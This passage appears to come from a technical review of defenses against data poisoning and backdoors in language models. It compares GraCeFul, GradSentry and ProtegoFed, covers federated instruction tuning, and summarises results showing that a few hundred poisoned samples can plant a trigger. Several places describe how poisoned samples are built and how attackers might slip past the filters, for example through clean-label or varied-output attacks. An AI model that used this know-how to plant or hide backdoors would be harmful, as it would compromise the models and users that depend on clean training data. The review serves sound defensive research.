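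However, the transform cannot separate samples by itself. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the group's method for data split among organizations, gives the transform's full formula. In that form it is a rotation, which leaves all distances and angles between samples unchanged. For example, it turns the two-entry gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (2.83, 1.41) and (2.83, −1.41). The distance between them is 2.83 both before and after, so a clustering method that works from distances or angles would give the same result with or without the transform.

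Only the next step, discarding the faster waves, can change the distances between samples. In the toy case, keeping only the first number of each pair leaves 2.83 for both samples, which makes them indistinguishable. Wu and colleagues introduce this step to save computation. *ProtegoFed* omits it, so removing the transform there would not change any distance.

GraCeFul also uses "frequency" differently from the account of how models learn, where it means how quickly a mapping's output changes with its input. In GraCeFul, it means how quickly the numbers in a gradient change from one row or column to the next. Rows follow the numbering of the vocabulary, where neighboring tokens may be unrelated. Renumbering the tokens would not change the model's behavior, but a different part of the gradient would count as low-frequency. Keeping the low-frequency part therefore probably works as a general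 form of compression.

GraCeFul computes its gradients before training on the poisoned data, when the model has learned neither the new task nor the backdoor, so the separation is not direct evidence of which one the model learns first.

Wu and colleagues compare different clustering methods and layers but omit a simple ablation, which is to run GraCeFul on the raw gradients without the transform. The pilot study behind the method compares transformed gradients only with the internal states that CUBE uses. GradSentry comes closest to this ablation. It uses the same layer without the transform and still finds the poisoned samples, but it also replaces the clustering with a different score.

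### Long answers as an alternative explanation

*GradSentry* offers its own explanation for the high scores. A clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already knows, whereas a poisoned one has to preserve normal behavior and also teach the link between trigger and output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. But a formula in the paper's appendix suggests something simpler. The output-layer gradient of one sample is

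G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over token positions. At position t, pₜ lists the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and hₜ is the model's internal state. Each term is one column times one row, so it has a single nonzero singular value, and a sum of T terms has at most T of them. Taking only some of the rows and columns cannot raise that number.

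The length of the answer therefore limits the score, if the sum covers only the answer. Clean answers in the four datasets average 4.8 to 5.6 tokens. Five tokens give at most five singular values, and the score would be only ln 5 / ln 16 = 0.58 even if all five were equal. The maximum for six tokens is 0.65, below the fallback threshold of 0.7, and seven tokens can barely reach the threshold. The attacks in both papers append the phrase about clicking a malicious link, which adds roughly a dozen tokens. A typical poisoned answer therefore has about 17 tokens, and its score can be as high as 1.

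So GradSentry may be detecting long answers. Neither paper controls for length, so this is an inference, but several results fit it. GradSentry's F1 depends heavily on the dataset and hardly at all on the attack. On NQ it is between 97.37% and 97.66% for all four attacks, which have very different triggers but the same appended phrase. The Bible-style trigger, which was the hardest for MuScleLoRA to defend against on SST-2, is no harder to detect than a nonsense word. WebQA, the dataset with the most false alarms, asks for all correct answers in a list, so some of its clean answers are probably long.

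GraCeFul may rely more on the repeated phrase than on its length. Samples that end in the same dozen tokens push the output layer in similar directions, and that alone could draw them into one group. The results from different layers fit this explanation. Gradients from the last attention layer work about as well as those from the output layer, but with gradients from the first layer, the three attacks succeeded 60 to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers amplifying frequency differences, but the last layers are also the closest to the words of the answer.

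In one test, Chen and colleagues clustered translations using only word counts, without gradients, and gave rarer words more weight. With 5% of the data poisoned, this found about 98% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. At 1%, it flagged 23 to 44% of the clean samples, so they normally run a small trusted model first and cluster only the samples whose responses differ from its output.

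It is unclear whether the sum in the formula covers only the answer's tokens. Chen and colleagues describe GraCeFul as joining input and output before it computes the gradient, but neither Wu and colleagues nor *GradSentry* specifies which tokens count towards the training error. If the tokens of the question and its instructions also count, the sum has nearly 90 terms for a FreebaseQA sample and more than 470 for a CoQA sample, and the length of the answer no longer caps the score. The reported thresholds suggest that only the answer's tokens count, because the best cutoff is about 0.76 on both datasets even though CoQA's inputs are more than five times as long.

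Length alone can't explain the cutoffs. Vicuna derives from Llama and splits text into the same tokens, but its best cutoff on FreebaseQA is often around 0.80. The score also depends on how well the model predicts each token, because a token's term is close to zero when the model already gives that token a high probability. The score may be closer to a count of the tokens in an answer that the model predicts poorly.

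Two quick checks would show how much the gradients add beyond answer length. One is to rank the samples by answer length alone and count how many poisoned ones rank at the top. The other is to run both filters on a dataset in which clean and poisoned answers are equally long.

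## Divided data, sparse poison and the risk to large language models

GraCeFul finds poisoned samples by comparing them with all the others, so it works best when one defender holds the whole dataset. Hospitals or banks that want to train a model together often can't pool their records, because privacy law restricts sharing. Federated instruction tuning lets them train one language model without exchanging data. A server sends the model and a set of LoRA matrices to each organization, called a client. Each client trains the matrices on its own instructions and answers and returns only the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

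P_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Pₖ

Here Pₖ stands for the matrices from client k, nₖ for its number of samples and n for the total. The server sends the average back to the clients, and the next round begins.

### Honest organizations with poisoned data

Most earlier defenses for this setting assume that a minority of clients are malicious and send manipulated updates. In the ProtegoFed paper, Zhao and colleagues instead consider an attacker who is an ordinary user. Clients collect chat logs, crowdsourced answers and third-party datasets, so such a user can plant poisoned samples in the data of many honest clients at once.

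In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) told ChatGPT to add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly", and it did so. A developer who later trained a model on that exchange would be using a poisoned sample. The researchers also divided question-answering data among ten clients and poisoned 10% of it. As a trigger, "Firstly" worked about as well as rare nonsense words, and the attacks succeeded 93 to nearly 100% of the time.

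With only 2% of the data poisoned at every client, attack success already exceeded 70%, and from 6% it leveled off near 95%. The ProtegoFed experiments also show backdoor behavior starting at about 2%. Spreading the poison evenly seems to help the attacker. When only four of the ten clients had poisoned data, at 10% each, the overall share was 4% and attack success was above 60%, compared with over 70% when 2% was spread evenly.

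Zhao, Hu and Liu's explanation is that poisoned samples with the same trigger and output push the weights in a similar direction at every client, so their effects add up when the server averages the updates. To measure this, they subtract the clean clients' average update from the affected clients' average update, which gives the "backdoor direction". They then divide the squared length of the part of the overall update along this direction by the squared length of the rest. If the clean clients' average update is (1, 0) and the affected clients' is (1, 0.4), the backdoor direction is (0, 1). With half the clients affected, the overall update is (1, 0.2) and the ratio is 0.04.

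In Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined, as one would expect if the model learns the backdoor early and then has little left to learn about it. The peak was highest when half the clients had poison. In the toy case, the ratio would keep rising as the share of poisoned clients grew past half. They attribute the fall they measured instead to the shrinking clean group, which makes the direction harder to estimate. The ratio can't be used to detect poisoning, because computing it requires knowing which clients are clean, and when every client has some poison there is no clean group to compare with.

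Defenses against malicious clients have a similar problem. Krum uses the updates that are closest to one another, and FreqFed clusters the updates and keeps the main group. Both kept attack success near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and both failed beyond that. In the ProtegoFed tests, where 10% of the data on each of the 25 clients was poisoned, the Badnets attack still succeeded 74 to 99% of the time under either defense.

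Running GraCeFul separately at each client doesn't solve the problem either. When WebQA was split among ten clients and 10% of each client's data was poisoned, GraCeFul found only 48.82% of the Badnets samples with Llama-2-7B, and the attack still succeeded 86.27% of the time. Its F1 of 21.25% implies that it removed about 166 poisoned samples and roughly 1,060 clean ones. Poison still made up about 8% of the remaining data, only slightly below the original 10%.

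### ProtegoFed: sharing cluster centers

ProtegoFed (March 2026) lets clients help one another find poisoned data without sharing their own data. It runs once, before the first round of training, and unlike MuScleLoRA, it needs no trusted samples.

1. Each client computes a gradient for every sample, applies the cosine transform and compresses the result to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar samples close together. It clusters the samples in two ways and keeps the result with the better-separated clusters. If both separate the samples poorly, it treats all of them as clean for the time being.
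2. Each client sends the server the center of its largest cluster, which is the average of the uncompressed gradients in it.
3. The server clusters these centers, averages the largest group and sends the resulting global center to every client.
4. Each client adds the global center to its own samples and clusters again. It trains on the samples that land in the same cluster as the global center and discards the rest.

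The table gives the Badnets results for data divided evenly among 25 clients, in percent.

| Dataset | Poison found, GraCeFul | Poison found, ProtegoFed | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, GraCeFul | Attack success, ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 67.69 | 100 | 98.08 | 79.72 | 0 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 | 100 | 78.15 | 0 | 0 |
| CoQA | 88.00 | 100 | 99.00 | 1.39 | 0 |
| NQ | 95.60 | 100 | 99.45 | 1.05 | 0 |

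Across four datasets and four attacks, ProtegoFed found 92 to 100% of the poisoned samples and reduced attack success to 0%. GraCeFul did as well on FreebaseQA, where each client had only 200 samples, so splitting the data does not always make it fail. WebQA was already GraCeFul's weakest dataset when one defender held all the data.

Part of ProtegoFed's improvement comes from using the gradient of one small LoRA matrix in the last layer, R in the earlier notation, which has 16,384 numbers instead of the output layer's 131 million. When Zhao and colleagues ran the whole procedure on WebQA with output-layer gradients, it found 76.31% of the Badnets samples, not far above GraCeFul's 67.69%. With the other LoRA matrix, L, it found only 36.92%, which they attribute to L's random starting values. A simpler explanation is that R starts at zero, so changing L has no effect on the model's output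 at first. L's gradient should then be zero for every sample, leaving nothing to cluster.

Sharing the centers matters most when some clients have far more poisoned data than others. In a test with no upper limit on a client's share of poisoned data, local clustering alone found only about half of the poisoned samples, and sharing the centers raised this to nearly 100%. In another test, 40% of clients had 10% poisoned data, and two other groups, each made up of 30% of clients, had 70% poisoned data from different attackers. Sharing the centers raised the share of poisoned samples found from 11.09% to 98.76%.

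That last result depends on the two poisoned groups having different attackers. The server treats the largest group of centers as clean, and the clean group outnumbered each poisoned group 40 to 30. A single attacker behind both poisoned groups could have had the majority. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when poison dominates at all clients, but they consider this unlikely because so much poison would damage ordinary performance and reveal the attack.

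When there was no attack, the method also lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. On FreebaseQA, it reduced the success rate of the Badnets attack to 0% on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The F1 scores imply that it wrongly discarded about 9% of the clean samples with Llama-3.2-1B and 7% with Gemma-2-9B, but almost none with most of the other models.

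ProtegoFed does not stop malicious clients. When 40% of clients colluded, the honest ones still found 99.49% of the poisoned samples in their own data, but the attack succeeded 40.29% of the time on the final model. Adding FreqFed at the server reduced this rate to 0%.

### A few hundred samples can be enough

The group usually describes an attack by the share of data that is poisoned, but for large models the number of poisoned samples may matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models got more data, and they also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount.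 Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and it worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

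The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to the group's setting. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned samples worked. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface.

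The study does not show that a few hundred documents can compromise a finished commercial model. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and more complex behavior might need more poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned samples in the group's tests is not far from the number in these attacks. In datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 samples, 10% poison means 340 to 500 samples. Federated models begin to show a backdoor at 2%, which would be only 70 to 100 samples in datasets of that size, though the model trains on each of them up to 100 times, once per round. The group has not tested the same few hundred poisoned samples among far more clean data. *GradSentry* tests poison shares as low as 1%, which is still about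 6,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### What false alarms cost when poison is rare

When poison is rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more discarded clean samples than poisoned ones. Under Badnets on WebQA, GradSentry had a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71.50%. With perfect recall,

precision = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.715 / 1.285 ≈ 0.56

so only 56% of the flagged samples were poisoned. To catch 340 poisoned samples, the filter also discarded about 270 of the 3,061 clean ones, or 9%. At that rate, a dataset of a million samples with 250 poisoned would lose about 90,000 clean samples, and only about 0.3% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

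This is only an illustration, because GradSentry sets a new threshold for each dataset. With so little poison, the scores would probably have no clear second peak, and the filter would fall back on its fixed threshold of 0.7. The false-alarm rates from tests on entirely clean data may be a better guide. The table applies those rates to the same million samples and assumes that the filter still catches all 250 poisoned ones.

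| Dataset that supplies the rate | Clean samples discarded | Clean samples lost per million | Share of flagged samples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.64% | about 106,000 | 0.2% |
| NQ | 0.58% | about 5,800 | 4% |
| FreebaseQA and CoQA | 0.06% | about 600 | 29% |

A developer with plenty of data might accept even the worst of these rates, since accuracy on WebQA barely fell. Losing data would matter more if most of it were of one kind. If GradSentry really detects long answers, as its results on WebQA suggest, it could remove most of the detailed answers from a mixed dataset.

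An imperfect filter can also be useful. If an attack needs 250 poisoned samples to get past the filter and the filter catches 90%, the attacker has to plant about 2,500. But the number needed varies with the task and the training settings. In the outside tests of GraCeFul on translation, the attack succeeded most of the time even when the filter missed fewer than 100 poisoned samples.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so a million samples would take 6 to 14 hours on one high-end processor, which is manageable for fine-tuning. GraCeFul would have to store about 8 terabytes of gradients before it could cluster them.

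*GradSentry* leaves pretraining to further research. The method scores samples with a model that has already been trained, whereas pretraining starts with an untrained one, so a developer would need another model to filter the data. Ordinary documents also run to hundreds of tokens. If clean samples score low because their answers are short, the gap between clean and poisoned samples could disappear.

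### Attacks whose output does not stand out

Almost all of the group's question-answering tests add the same phrase about a malicious link to the answer. *GradSentry* tests an attacker who knows the method. This attacker pads the question with ordinary sentences and keeps the first 50 or 70% of the correct answer, but then adds the same phrase. According to the paper, the filter still had perfect recall because changes to the question cannot hide the abnormal ending of the answer. By the same reasoning, an attack without such an ending might escape the filter. The paper also describes a stronger attacker who would search for poisoned texts with low scores, but does not test one.

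When Zhao and colleagues linked one trigger to four different outputs, ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned samples. They argue that varying the output also makes the attack ineffective, since it succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defense. In their view, a backdoor must be low-frequency to work well, which also makes it detectable.

The test doesn't establish that much, because no model can learn to predict which of the four outputs should follow if nothing in the input indicates it. An attacker could instead choose outputs that vary in a predictable way, such as a plausible wrong answer to each question or a hostile tone towards one company. A model could learn such a rule, and the poisoned answers would not share a phrase.

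Another kind of attack, called "clean-label", leaves the output correct. To attack a sentiment classifier this way, the attacker adds the trigger only to positive reviews, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The group's attacks are all "dirty-label", meaning they change the output. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defenses against both kinds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average attack success.

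| Defense | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | around 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | around 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

To explain the split, Zeng and colleagues broke the models' internal activity into separate features. In dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features became strongly active only when a poisoned model met a trigger. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the features also took part in ordinary processing. They conclude that no single fixed assumption is likely to hold for both kinds of attack. Yet their method, which resets suspicious features to the values found in a clean model, reduced attack success to 15.4% or less in every case. So one defense can work against both kinds, at least if the defender has a clean model to compare with.

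They did not test any of the group's methods. GraCeFul and GradSentry may struggle with clean-label attacks because both use the output layer's gradient, and a correct answer does little to make that gradient unusual. The trigger still changes the model's internal state, which also affects the gradient, so the gradient might still show some sign of the poisoning.

### How well results carry over to other tests

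Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, trained four models on data with five kinds of backdoor that made them obey harmful requests. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Four existing defenses lowered the average success rate to between 49.0% and 71.5%. The best was CleanGen, which screens out suspicious words as the model writes.

Halloran and Bhatt's own defense has another language model rewrite every training sample, using similar harmless samples as a guide. This lowered the average to 30.7%. Rewriting doesn't require anyone to identify the poison, but it leaves a considerable risk. Halloran and Bhatt didn't compare it with any method that filters samples, so their results aren't direct evidence about GraCeFul or GradSentry.

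There is reason for caution about the group's tests. In *GradSentry*'s experiments, CleanGen cut attack success to 0.3% or less in all 16 cases, although it badly damaged accuracy. Against harmful compliance, it left attack success at 49.0%. The models and training settings also differed, but an added phrase may simply be easier to block than harmful compliance. CRoW's results vary just as much. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it left attack success at 11.6 to 21.5% in Zeng and colleagues' dirty-label tests and at 66.3% on average in Halloran and Bhatt's.

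Such differences are common in the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, most of them for images, and ran 2,798 successful experiments. Several defenses that worked on small images failed on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, and most did not discuss how the defense affects a clean model.

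The review covers nine conferences and leaves out the two where MuScleLoRA and GraCeFul appeared. By the review's standards, GradSentry is better tested than many defenses, with results for an adaptive attacker, clean data and running time. But the group's usual poison ratio, 10%, is higher than the 1% and 5% that Abad and colleagues found most common. Most of the group's results are for Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and the newest models it tested, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, date from 2024.

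### Models that arrive with a backdoor

Filtering the training data cannot help if the model already had a backdoor when the defender downloaded it. The group's *Patronus* (2025) addresses this case by searching the downloaded model for triggers. In tests on three attacks, at its most thorough setting, it found 99 to 100% of the triggers when scored by token and 77 to 86% by whole word. LMSanitator, an earlier method, found 70 to 85% by token and 42 to 66% by whole word.

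Patronus's thorough search took 12 to 32 hours, compared with 4 to 12 for LMSanitator. A faster version took 2 to 5 hours and still found 89 to 94% by token, but only 59 to 78% by word.
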